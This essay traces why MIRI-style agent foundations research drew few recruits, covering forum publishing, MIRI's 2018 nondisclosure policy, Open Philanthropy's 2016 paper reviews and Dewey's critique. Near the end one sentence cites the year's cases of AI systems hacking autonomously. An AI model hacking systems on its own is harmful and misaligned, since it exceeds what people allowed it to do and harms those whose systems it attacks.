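By 2020 agent foundations researchers were publishing mainly on forums. When asked for the highlights of his year, Abram Demski picked four forum posts and called one of them a "large-ish decision theory result". Scott Garrabrant presented Cartesian frames, his new way of describing an agent's choices, as a series of posts.

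It is hard to say how much academics outside the community cited this work. Riedel and Deibel collected citation counts for nearly all the conventional papers in their catalog, but did not separate citations by outsiders from those by other safety researchers. Their catalog also has 358 items from the web, 161 of them posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Google Scholar, the search engine most academics use to count citations, records no citations for such posts.

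Two cases suggest that format mattered. Barasz and colleagues wrote up the FairBot result as an ordinary paper, and computer scientists with no connection to MIRI later cited and extended it. A researcher who turned a forum post into a preprint reported 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more since. But Richard Ngo recalled a logic professor telling him that a 2013 paper by Christiano and others, on how a logical system can assign probabilities to its own truths, belonged in every logic textbook. If the professor was right, logicians had overlooked a result in their own subject even though it was available as a paper, so format cannot have been the only obstacle.

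### What a journal or conference gives a newcomer

Suppose a doctoral student in logic proves a new result about when one agent can trust another. If she sends it to a journal, the editor has to find a qualified reviewer. Acceptance will count towards her thesis and her next job, so her supervisor has a reason to let her spend six months on the problem. Other logicians may find the paper years later in a search. If she posts the proof on the Alignment Forum instead, she may have useful comments by the next morning, but her department will probably see it as a hobby.

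| What she needs | Journal or conference | Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Expert feedback | An editor looks for a qualified reader, who may take months | Comments in hours or days, from whoever is interested |
| A credential | Employers and funders in other fields recognize it | Upvotes mean little outside the forum |
| A supervisor's permission | Publishing papers is part of the job | The supervisor has to care about the subject already |
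| Discovery by strangers | Scholarly search engines index it and track citations | Mostly people who already read the forum |

Newcomers were unhappy with forum posts as a credential. *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* complained that upvotes reward posts for being popular or easy to read, and that forum posts earn no credibility outside the field. LessWrong offered writers feedback on their drafts, but the post said this probably would not match a journal's reviews. *An Alignment Journal*, a 2026 series of posts about plans for a new journal, similarly complains that a few popular forum pieces attract deep scrutiny while the rest often get no expert review. Academics also get no credit for commenting on forums, so the experts whose opinions beginners most need have little reason to take part.

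The same series also criticizes conventional venues, describing journals as slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with alignment, and reviewers at machine learning conferences as rushed and weakly motivated. A scientist who moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought publishing there was far better, because waiting for peer review slows the exchange of ideas. In the discussion under *Publish or perish*, a forum post urging alignment researchers to write more papers, one full-time researcher wrote that two years of alignment work had produced no peer-reviewed papers, that none of it would have suited a machine learning conference, and that the decision not to publish was "not even a close call".

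That was a reasonable choice for someone who already had an income and readers, but a beginner needs a way to get both. Outside readers can also catch mistakes that insiders miss. One critic of publishing on forums thought that much of what is considered progress there would not survive peer review, because it repeats work the writer has never heard of.

One commenter on the 2022 post about breaking in said that people working in a field without a paradigm can either find flaws in someone else's framework or build a useful new one. The commenter thought almost all forum posts on agent foundations did the former, because social media rewards criticism, and compared the researchers to "a bunch of crabs in a bucket." The commenter published mainly on arXiv, where AI researchers post their papers, and advised newcomers not to chase upvotes or MIRI's attention. The advice is probably sound, but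 newcomers who followed it had to find an audience outside the one group that cared about these problems.

### No venue for being less confused

In a footnote to MIRI's 2018 update, Soares gave a more basic reason for the shortage of papers. He knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they had become a little less confused about something. He valued logical induction because it was now possible to write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. He did not care much about the particular algorithm or expect machine learning researchers to use it.

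A reviewer at an AI conference normally wants to know what a new algorithm does better than the old ones, and logical induction offers little by that standard. Soares added that an insight of this kind usually sounds obvious once stated, so it does not look like much of an achievement. He admitted that his own academic papers had therefore done "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about and why the result helped, and he apologized. Readers who tried to work out the motivation from MIRI's papers often misunderstood it deeply.

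This is a serious problem for recruitment, because the question behind a theorem is what might have persuaded a student to join.

But Soares's explanation accounts for only part of the gap. A respected AI conference accepted the grain of truth paper, which proved a theorem about a problem that game theorists had already posed. MIRI's work on decision theory also had potential readers in philosophy, where people regularly publish on Newcomb-like puzzles. That side of academia is still growing. In August 2026, LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026) announced a free journal that covers decision theory, formal epistemology and the philosophy of AI. So MIRI's researchers could have published more of their results than they did, though they would have had to rewrite them for people with other interests. Soares had other uses for his time, and he thought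 that MIRI's senior staff had never been especially good at explaining their work.

### Ngo's defense of working without papers

Ngo argued in 2026 that the academic paper is part of the problem. He agreed that scientists should settle disputes with experiments or rigorous proofs, but thought it a mistake to also require them to develop their ideas in paper-sized units that they must defend separately. Newton, Adam Smith and Darwin developed their ideas in books and letters, and Einstein did not encounter peer review until decades after his main discoveries. Ngo argued that researchers who must publish regularly to keep their jobs study whatever is easy to prove something about.

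Ngo's examples come from machine learning. Until recently, almost all the theory of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) dealt with the "tabular" case, in which a system meets so few situations that it can keep a separate entry for each one. This is unrealistic but makes proofs easier. Learning theorists also spent decades on models with fewer adjustable numbers than data points, although neural networks usually have far more. Ngo suspected that this too was partly for convenience.

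Rif Saurous, a graduate student in one of the leading laboratories for this theory around 2000, corrected Ngo on the second example. Saurous and his colleagues had sincerely believed that limiting a model's flexibility was the key to learning, in both brains and machines, and their best models had about one adjustable number per data point. But he also remembered that they had dismissed neural networks partly because the alternative had better theory and was easier to train, and that they had let these two reasons reinforce each other. His account supports Ngo's broader claim that a field can drift towards what it can prove, though the drift was less cynical than Ngo first made it sound.

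Ngo's argument defends how agent foundations researchers worked better than it defends how they communicated. Darwin spent years developing his theory privately and then wrote a book that any educated person could read. Agent foundations researchers have mostly written long series of posts that assume familiarity with earlier ones. Ngo also admits that the quality of conceptual work is often hard to judge at the time. A young researcher who took his advice would need several years of funding for work that no outsider could evaluate, and few people had such funding.

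Many people now think the field lacked a suitable venue. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that academic journals and conferences still don't serve abstract and long-term alignment research well, and ILIAD's organizers had begun to publish a small set of reviewed conference papers themselves. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), who announced the new alignment journal, wanted it to take work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. Riedel had also compiled the 2020 catalog.

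*The Alignment Journal*, a later announcement from the same year, lists agent foundations among the journal's subjects. The journal comes close to what Soares wanted. Its editors will consider failed attempts to formalize an idea if the writer can explain the failure, and they will judge papers by their insight and won't require strict novelty. They began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

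Some of the work may still not fit in the journal. A philosopher asked whether it would take speculative work whose author was not yet clear about it. One of the organizers answered that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new journal, but also thought a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters. Much of agent foundations is half-formed thinking of this kind, so perhaps no journal could have published it at that stage.

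### The decision to stop publishing

MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy on Thanksgiving 2018, less than a month after the Alignment Forum launched. It would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous work, and contrasted it with the usual practice of posting papers openly.

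Soares's best-known reason for not publishing was that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that an engineer knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer without speeding them up, and MIRI could safely publish ideas of that kind. Probability theory does not by itself enable a computer to recognize a cat, but it was central to the invention of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, and it might take years to see where an idea led, so Soares preferred to wait before publishing.

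Some researchers at MIRI, including Soares, noticed that the worry was also making them shy away from ideas whose risks they had not yet considered. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process, people reported that they could think more freely. Under the new policy they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share.

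Soares had other reasons, unrelated to danger. He thought MIRI would make faster progress if its staff did not have to explain themselves, just as some startups work in secret to keep their focus. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas, which he compared to Faraday's notebooks before Maxwell turned them into equations.

If MIRI withheld research mainly to guard dangerous knowledge, having fewer recruits may have been justified. If it did so mainly to save time, it was giving up one of the few ways strangers could learn to do the work. Faraday's notebooks, for example, would have been very useful to someone who wanted to become his assistant, even though an engineer would have had little use for them.

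Soares listed the costs himself:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that could speed up their own work.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

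He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, and they were the reason MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. He thought MIRI could adopt it now because money was less tight and outreach no longer seemed to be its particular strength. He promised to work hard to offset some of the loss in recruitment, mainly through workshops, fellowships and personal contact. He also warned that many people find MIRI's outlook strange until they have spent months or years around it. He recommended that they start with Yudkowsky's books and essays, the workshops, or time with people in or near MIRI, none of which required reading current research.

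One reader replied that secrecy was a very bad strategy for building a field, but Soares had said plainly that MIRI was not trying to build one.

### What people outside could see

In explaining the policy, Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, the question from the 2014 agenda of how a system can trust its successors. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but he was not spending much time on papers. Anyone who had picked this problem from the agenda now knew that MIRI had solved a version of it but did not know how.

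Two years later, Riedel and Deibel found that, apart from some blog posts, the only 2020 papers from MIRI in their catalog were ones it had released as preprints several years earlier. This slightly understates MIRI's output. Its newsletter that month announced a new paper by Evan Hubinger comparing 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, though that paper surveyed other approaches and was not agent foundations work. DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also published less in 2020, and the catalog's total of conventional technical papers from safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop but suspected that some of it came from missing data or the pandemic.

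MIRI kept publishing some research. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Bourgon described Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" as its most interesting public work of the year. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one has considered. But he explained that MIRI also kept most of its older lines of research private, and that the public part was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole." Readers could follow Garrabrant's and Kosoy's work, but they could not tell from it which research MIRI as a whole considered worthwhile.

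The Alignment Newsletter's writer described a small example of the effect in 2022. The newsletter was a regular digest of safety research, and its writer had summarized almost every substantial public piece from MIRI in recent years. The writer also had a standing offer to help MIRI produce more summaries, but stopped reminding MIRI about it after MIRI changed its publishing policy. People who wanted to learn the field noticed that the newsletter was mostly about machine learning. The writer attributed this to safety researchers who worked on machine learning producing more public work.

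Secrecy also hid MIRI's failures. One aspiring researcher complained that for some topics nobody outside knew what MIRI had tried or why it had not worked, so newcomers could not check its conclusions or avoid repeating its mistakes. The researcher also suspected that people held back unusual ideas because they assumed MIRI had already tried them in private. This is a guess about other people's motives, but a plausible one. Mathematicians often hesitate to start on a problem when they have heard that a stronger group is working on it, and here they could not find out whether MIRI was working on it.

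Soares eventually reported that the secret research had largely failed, but his explanation was brief. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it, partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought they had. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some of the staff who had worked on it left, and others tried to rescue it.

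Outsiders could not help choose between these three explanations without seeing the work. If the theory was wrong, a description of the mistake might have kept others from repeating it, and if MIRI had carried it out badly, someone else might have done better. Staff later pointed out that MIRI was cutting back this newer research, not agent foundations, but potential recruits could easily have missed the distinction because both were largely private and MIRI presented them as approaches to the same problem.

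### How much can the policy explain?

The policy of not publishing came too late to explain why agent foundations was small to begin with. In the four years after the 2014 agenda, MIRI issued technical reports, ran workshops and invited contributions to its forum, but no sizable agent foundations group appeared elsewhere.

Hiring did not fall immediately after MIRI cut back on publishing. MIRI nearly met its hiring target for the end of 2019, mostly through workshops, as Soares had planned. The pandemic then interrupted the workshops and in-person internships, and MIRI had little new public research to attract people instead. The policy of publishing less may have done more harm from 2020 onwards, when interest in AI safety was growing quickly, than in its first year.

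Publishing openly was not enough to recruit many researchers. Kosoy's work was public, as was most of the work at Dovetail and by independent researchers such as John Wentworth, yet Kosoy's group and Dovetail stayed very small. Both groups had much less money and reputation than MIRI, so they do not show how well MIRI would have recruited if it had kept publishing.

Even on a generous estimate, MIRI's decision to stop publishing explains less than half of the decline in agent foundations' share of technical AI safety. If MIRI had kept publishing and this had doubled the number of agent foundations researchers at the 2023 peak, the share would have been about 6% instead of 3%, still below what it roughly was in 2016.

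Publishing on forums probably mattered more than the later period of not publishing, because it lasted throughout the program's history and fits what we know about who joined. People who read LessWrong found the problems easily, while logicians and philosophers who did not would have needed luck or a friend to find them. But researchers in other parts of AI safety posted on the same forums and still recruited widely, because their results also reached conferences that outsiders attended. Agent foundations may have stayed on the forums partly because established academics did not want it, in which case better venues would have reached people who were going to reject it.

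## Did outside experts stay away because they judged the research unpromising?

Most AI researchers never read an agent foundations paper, so their absence does not show what they would have thought of one. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to read some of these papers before it decided on its grant to MIRI, though it knew of few people with the right background to assess MIRI's research.

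### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five results, all on highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

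The academics and the advisors answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained the plan to MIRI in an email published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). The academics were to judge whether the results were new, hard to get and useful for understanding how to reason with limited computing power, and the advisors were to judge how much such work would reduce the risks from advanced AI. So four of the twelve reviewers gave the verdict on whether the research was promising for safety.

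### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. It was much less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisors thought versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors thought a supervised student would have been much faster. The estimate is harsh, but it covers only five results, and the selection favored work by newer staff.

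Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the three finished papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The paper with the worst reviews was about making predictions when the answers arrive later and later, as when someone guesses the results of ever longer computations. One academic thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, found gaps in the main proof, and considered it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a paper about limited computing power.

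Academics were also lukewarm about a paper on "inductive coherence", a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One reviewer complained that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. For an input of size 10, that means something like 2 to the power of 2¹⁰, a number with 309 digits. The reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities." Yet the reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area and was already working on how people with limited computing power should make decisions, but didn't want to work on MIRI's version of the question.

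The exception was a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how a program can trust its successors. Löb's theorem is an obstacle when both use the same axioms, but a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. They measured a system's strength by how many infinite sets of a certain enormous size it assumes to exist. A system that assumes n + 1 of them can trust the proofs of a system that assumes n, so a program that starts with a large enough n can approve as many generations of successors as its makers planned for. They built this into the HOL theorem prover, and as far as their academic reviewer knew, nobody had done it in a general-purpose system before.

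That reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Universities could have trained a few more every year, but they mostly taught more fashionable subjects. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one outsider qualified to review the paper.

The advisors admired the paper, but that did not make them want more research like it. One called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research." This advisor expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it helped, so the systems would rarely run into the problem Fallenstein and Kumar addressed. Another advisor doubted the problem would matter in practice but rated the paper about as promising as other safety research.

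### MIRI's forecast of the reviews

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that the reviewers probably would not be impressed without time for much more discussion. MIRI expected this whether or not it had made substantial progress. Before the reviews came in, Soares estimated the chance that an academic would call each paper good, "meh" or bad.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the academics thought |
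|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clear and apparently correct, but not very interesting |
| Predictions with delayed answers | 8% | 57% | 35% | Easy results, with gaps in a proof |
| Vanessa Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed opinions |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive |

He was roughly right about three papers and wrong about the one that reviewers liked. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. After an academic reported some, he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

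Predicting that experts will be unimpressed is not evidence that they are wrong, because someone doing mediocre work could make the same prediction. But if MIRI was right that good and bad work would get similar reviews, the reviews shouldn't have changed anyone's mind much. Open Philanthropy knew about this problem but saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

Soares had a better reply about the two papers that looked easy, though he agreed that neither was compelling on its own. The inductive coherence method keeps its probabilities consistent with logical relations, so once it has established that two claims cannot both be true, it never gives them probabilities that add up to more than 1. The method for delayed answers learns from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of pi, it assigns equal probability to a distant digit being a 3 or a 5. MIRI's researchers were surprised to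 find that the simple ways of getting these two abilities were incompatible, and their attempts to combine the abilities led to logical induction.

A reviewer who read only one of these papers would probably have missed the conflict. An advisor who had also read MIRI's blog noticed it and thought it might lead to something more exciting than the paper itself.

Yudkowsky also expected good work in this field to look unimpressive. He thought techniques usable in a safe AI system would have simple cores, explainable in about three paragraphs, and that any reviewer who had not spent five years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell such an idea from one that is merely simple, and a young academic would get little credit for either.

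MIRI's preference for uncrowded problems also hurt its standing with outside experts. Soares wrote that MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", such as using Löb's theorem in game theory. Few experts would recognize such work as a contribution to their own subject.

Soares later admitted that he had explained MIRI's thinking badly. When Dewey wrote down his understanding of it midway through the review, Soares discovered many misunderstandings. A critic in the forum discussion that followed still saw little hope of MIRI winning over the wider AI community if it could not convince Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before and had spent 100 hours on its agenda.

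### Dewey's argument from the lack of advocates

Dewey set out his own view in 2017, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work*. He thought parts of it were very likely mistaken, but he preferred to publish it and let people correct him.

He gave HRAD perhaps a 25% chance of applying to the first advanced AI systems. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete, axiomatic description of good reasoning to fix or design a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff's scheme had existed for years and seemed to have inspired a few researchers, but not to have been applied.

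He also argued that HRAD had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising:

1. If HRAD were good basic science of AI, a reasonable number of outside AI researchers would recognize it, even if its style was unfamiliar.
2. If it applied to systems like today's, they would find it much more interesting.
3. Few of them strongly supported it, including those who had thought carefully about the risks of AI.
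4. So HRAD is less likely to be good basic science, and less likely to apply to systems like today's.

Dewey accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing explained some of the lack of interest. But if social barriers had been the main problem, he would have expected careless and dismissive reviews, and the reviewers had generally described the papers thoughtfully and accurately and praised the one by Fallenstein and Kumar. He gave most weight to the four advisors, who took alignment seriously and whose reasoning he knew well. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, objects that Dewey was deferring to researchers who did not yet take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. That may be true of the academics but not of the advisors.

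Because of these two doubts, Dewey estimated that HRAD had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI by the time advanced AI became possible, if it reached a high level of maturity and there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research, mainly on training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, because HRAD would add little if that research succeeded. Both estimates assume that HRAD had matured, so neither is the chance that MIRI would succeed.

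A 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is a good reason to work on something, and one reader wrote that as many people as were available should work on a topic with those odds. Dewey wanted enough HRAD research for AI researchers to come across it and perhaps become advocates, and he thought MIRI's existing size was about right for that. He also expected most of the value of safety funding to come from bringing more people into the field, and thought HRAD was worse at this because so few AI researchers supported it. This reasoning is partly circular, because the lack of supporters became a reason to spend less on finding them.

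### How much does the lack of advocates prove?

Having few advocates is weaker evidence against a research program if good research of this kind often goes unnoticed. As a made-up example, suppose someone gives a research program a 30% chance of being promising, and thinks an unpromising program has a 95% chance of having few advocates. If a promising program has a 50% chance of having few advocates, then finding few lowers the 30% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.665), or about 18%. If a promising program has an 80% chance of having few advocates, perhaps because hardly anyone has heard of it, the 30% falls only to about 27%.

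One person who commented on Dewey's essay after four years in machine learning thought MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar", so the AI community's reaction was very little evidence of its merit. The twelve reviewers had read the papers, but most of the thousands of researchers who showed no interest had not.

Counting outside advocates also misses outsiders who liked the work enough to join MIRI. Another commenter listed contributors to MIRI's forum who could have served as reviewers, including Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat. None of these three worked at MIRI when Open Philanthropy did its review, but all had joined by the time of the comment. Only a few people joined this way, though, and they had come through MIRI's own forum, so they hardly count as independent experts.

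The same commenter complained that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favored an approach to alignment based on it. Someone pointed out in reply that Christiano had begun by pursuing MIRI's approach and probably knew its work better than anyone outside MIRI. He was also the most optimistic of the four about that work. MIRI's supporters therefore have some reason to think that more study would have won over other experts, but Christiano too had moved to machine learning.

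Soares also replied to the essay and mostly accepted its summary of MIRI's reasons. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He considered the work of Shannon and Turing better examples of useful theory, along with Bayesian probability, which helps researchers justify and understand machine learning methods. He hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would help in the same way.

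Another reader compared HRAD to temporal logic, which engineers use to state exact requirements for software whose processes share data, such as "a process that wants a resource will eventually get it." Temporal logic does not describe the whole program, but it helps engineers avoid a class of mistakes. If HRAD could do something similar, Dewey's demand for a complete description would be too strict. Dewey called the comparison interesting.

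### Value specification and decision theory

Dewey looked at MIRI's other topics to test whether poor communication explained the lack of interest. MIRI had also proposed research on corrigibility and on value specification, which is how to state goals that match what people want. Researchers and students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing papers on both. Stuart Russell, who leads the center, had made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work, and Open Philanthropy's advisors consistently found these topics more promising than agent foundations. If MIRI's style or reputation had been enough to keep academics away, they would have ignored these topics too.

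MIRI's reputation probably deterred some outside researchers. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. But this would have affected all of MIRI's topics, so it doesn't explain why academics took up only some of them.

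The comparison does not show that academics rejected HRAD on its merits either, because value specification was much easier to fit into their existing work. A commenter noted that techniques for learning values were becoming popular in mainstream machine learning, and a doctoral student could have trained a system to infer someone's goals from their behavior and published the results. Logical uncertainty offered few projects like that. Experts may therefore have chosen the problems they could make progress on, without judging the others unimportant.

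Dewey cited decision theory as a counter-example. He was pretty sure that MIRI's work was a very significant step forward for philosophers who study rational choice. He based this mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated the work, partly on the lack of good objections, and a little on his own judgment. Far fewer philosophers supported the work than he expected, but he kept his high opinion of it and blamed social dynamics and poor communication.

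This is awkward for his main argument, because he believed that most experts in one subject had overlooked good work by MIRI. He admitted that the same thing could have happened with AI researchers. He thought it unlikely because he knew philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely and admired it, but no comparable group of AI researchers who admired HRAD. The distinction is reasonable, though it depends on the opinions of a handful of people in each subject.

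Soares reported in 2016 that professional decision theorists had shown a lot of interest in MIRI's approach at a conference in Cambridge the year before, and an academic in the same discussion had heard similar things. But a philosopher who likes a new theory of choice can discuss it in a paper without changing jobs. Even warm approval from experts would not necessarily have produced recruits. Computer scientists who used the FairBot result, for example, then went back to their own research.

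### What changed in 2017

Open Philanthropy renewed and increased its support for MIRI in 2017, sooner than it had planned, largely because a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. The machine learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered this researcher outstanding, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. After the review, it saw a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, though its advisors' opinions on balance still left it skeptical.

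The new review supports part of MIRI's reply to the earlier reviews. Academics had been unimpressed by two preliminary papers, but an excellent researcher was impressed by the result that came out of them. However, asking enough people might turn up one favorable opinion anyway, and the favorable review did not start a trend outside MIRI.

### The forecast about deep learning

The advisors agreed most strongly that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. MIRI was less willing to guess at dates. *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016) put smarter-than-human AI 15 to 150 years away, and warned that progress would probably speed up as AI approached human ability, leaving little time to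 change research directions.

Ten years later, we seem to be in the advisors' scenario. Deep learning produced the systems that now prove research-level theorems and write most of the code for projects like the FairBot proofs in Lean. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations himself, wrote in 2026 that events had vindicated the people who expected existing methods to be enough, since researchers had come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

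The advisors also seem to have been right, so far, that agent foundations would be of little use for such systems. One early contributor, whom Barasz and colleagues credited with the main FairBot result, told Ngo that the field has little connection to the alignment of the AI systems now in development. This person loved it as "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and disliked overselling it. Companies adopted methods close to the ones Dewey preferred, in which AI systems learn from human examples and feedback. Dewey had said that successful applications to existing AI systems would be most likely to raise his opinion of HRAD. The experiments relating language models to Solomonoff's scheme are a small step in that direction, but they concern prediction rather than agents.

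It is less clear that the advisors were right about what safety requires. Like them, Soares expected that, by default, nobody would have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He disagreed with them about how hard it would be to align such systems, and about whether basic research could change which kind of system came first. It did not, but people still disagree about how hard such systems are to align.

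Current models have reassured some of them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. But the article concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Ngo thought it bizarre to call technical safety surprisingly good after the year's cases of AI systems hacking autonomously.

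Dewey wrote in 2017 that significant problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD and more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general. The hacking cases might count as such problems, but the rapid progress of deep learning has created a different problem for agent foundations. Dewey assumed in both of his credences that HRAD had time to mature, which now looks doubtful for a program with so few researchers, unless AI systems can do much of the theory themselves.

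## Did insularity and deference to the founders keep people out?

Dewey doubted that social barriers were the main reason so few experts supported agent foundations, because the academic reviewers had treated MIRI's papers fairly. But Open Philanthropy had asked those reviewers to read the papers, while most other outsiders probably came across the community around MIRI before its theorems. Critics often call that community insular, meaning its members talk, hire and judge mostly among themselves.

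The complaint can mean at least three things. MIRI and its circle may have had too little contact with academics in related subjects. They may have deferred too much to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepting conclusions because of who held them. Or their manners, jargon and favorite books may have put people off. A group can have one of these faults without the others. A philosophy department, for example, can ignore every other department while its members argue freely with each other.

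| Claim | Whom it would keep out | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little contact with academics | Logicians, learning theorists and others who already had the skills | Relevant work that MIRI overlooked, and academics who joined once someone approached them |
| Deference to the founders | People who disagreed with them and, once they lost hope, people who believed them | Newcomers who took up or dropped the research because of what the founders thought of it |
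| Off-putting manners and reading | Anyone who met the community before the research | Capable people who looked at the material, lost interest and can say why |

Nobody has gathered this evidence systematically. What exists is mostly accounts by people who know the community well, and many of them like it.

### Contact with academics

Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI used to fund, said in December 2024 that MIRI had made important progress in agent foundations but had missed an opportunity to do much more. She blamed poor organization, some groupthink, and a habit of looking for problems that suited MIRI's tools instead of better tools. She also thought that hubris had led MIRI to engage too little with earlier research. When someone asked for examples, she named learning theory (the mathematics of generalizing from data), complexity theory (how much computing a problem requires) and control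 theory (how to steer a system towards a target).

These subjects have many trained researchers, so neglecting them could have lost the program recruits. A complexity theorist reading a paper about reasoning with limited computing power can see what is new, and may want to extend it, if the paper starts from her field's definitions and open problems. Otherwise she has to translate it first, and she may decide that its authors don't know the field. One of the 2016 reviewers reacted in roughly this way despite already working on a closely related question. Kosoy cited those reviews as an early warning about MIRI's "not invented here" attitude, but she thought the attitude was self-reinforcing and that little could have been done about it.

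The supporter of agent foundations who had found two people at the field's table at EA Global made a similar complaint in the discussion of *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*. They called MIRI's view of itself "rather insular" but thought this partly justified, because MIRI had done most of the interesting research and employed many of the smartest people. They wanted sabbaticals for prominent academics and scholarships for young people, which research on aligning ordinary machine-learning systems already seemed to have. Many academics still found the dangers of highly capable AI silly, but the supporter thought serious engagement could change their minds.

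Open Philanthropy also worried in 2016 about MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia, but its concern was that only one of MIRI's staff, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning. Its intuition was that safety research works best when it stays close to the latest machine learning. MIRI could have met this objection by hiring more people like Taylor without adding anyone to agent foundations. Kosoy's complaint is more relevant to recruitment because people trained in learning theory or complexity theory had skills the program could use.

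MIRI's isolation was partly deliberate. In its 2018 update, board member Anna Salamon approvingly described the organization as sitting "reclusively off by itself" and leaving outreach to others. Soares argued that solitary or geographically isolated people have often done early-stage scientific work. He suggested that isolation lets them develop a new way of dividing up a subject without constantly translating it into the language others use. This may help with discovery, but newcomers from other subjects need that translation.

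Kosoy's group, CORAL, offers a small test of whether closer ties to existing mathematics would have brought in more people. Her agenda draws on learning theory. She thinks contributors should mostly have at least PhD-level knowledge, but she also has plenty of work for strong mathematicians who like fairly concrete problems and don't want to do philosophy. This should appeal to some of the people MIRI overlooked, yet CORAL had only about two full-time equivalents in 2025. The test is weak because CORAL had little money and could not have hired many people anyway, but it gives no sign that a large group of theorists would have joined if the research had been framed in terms familiar to them.

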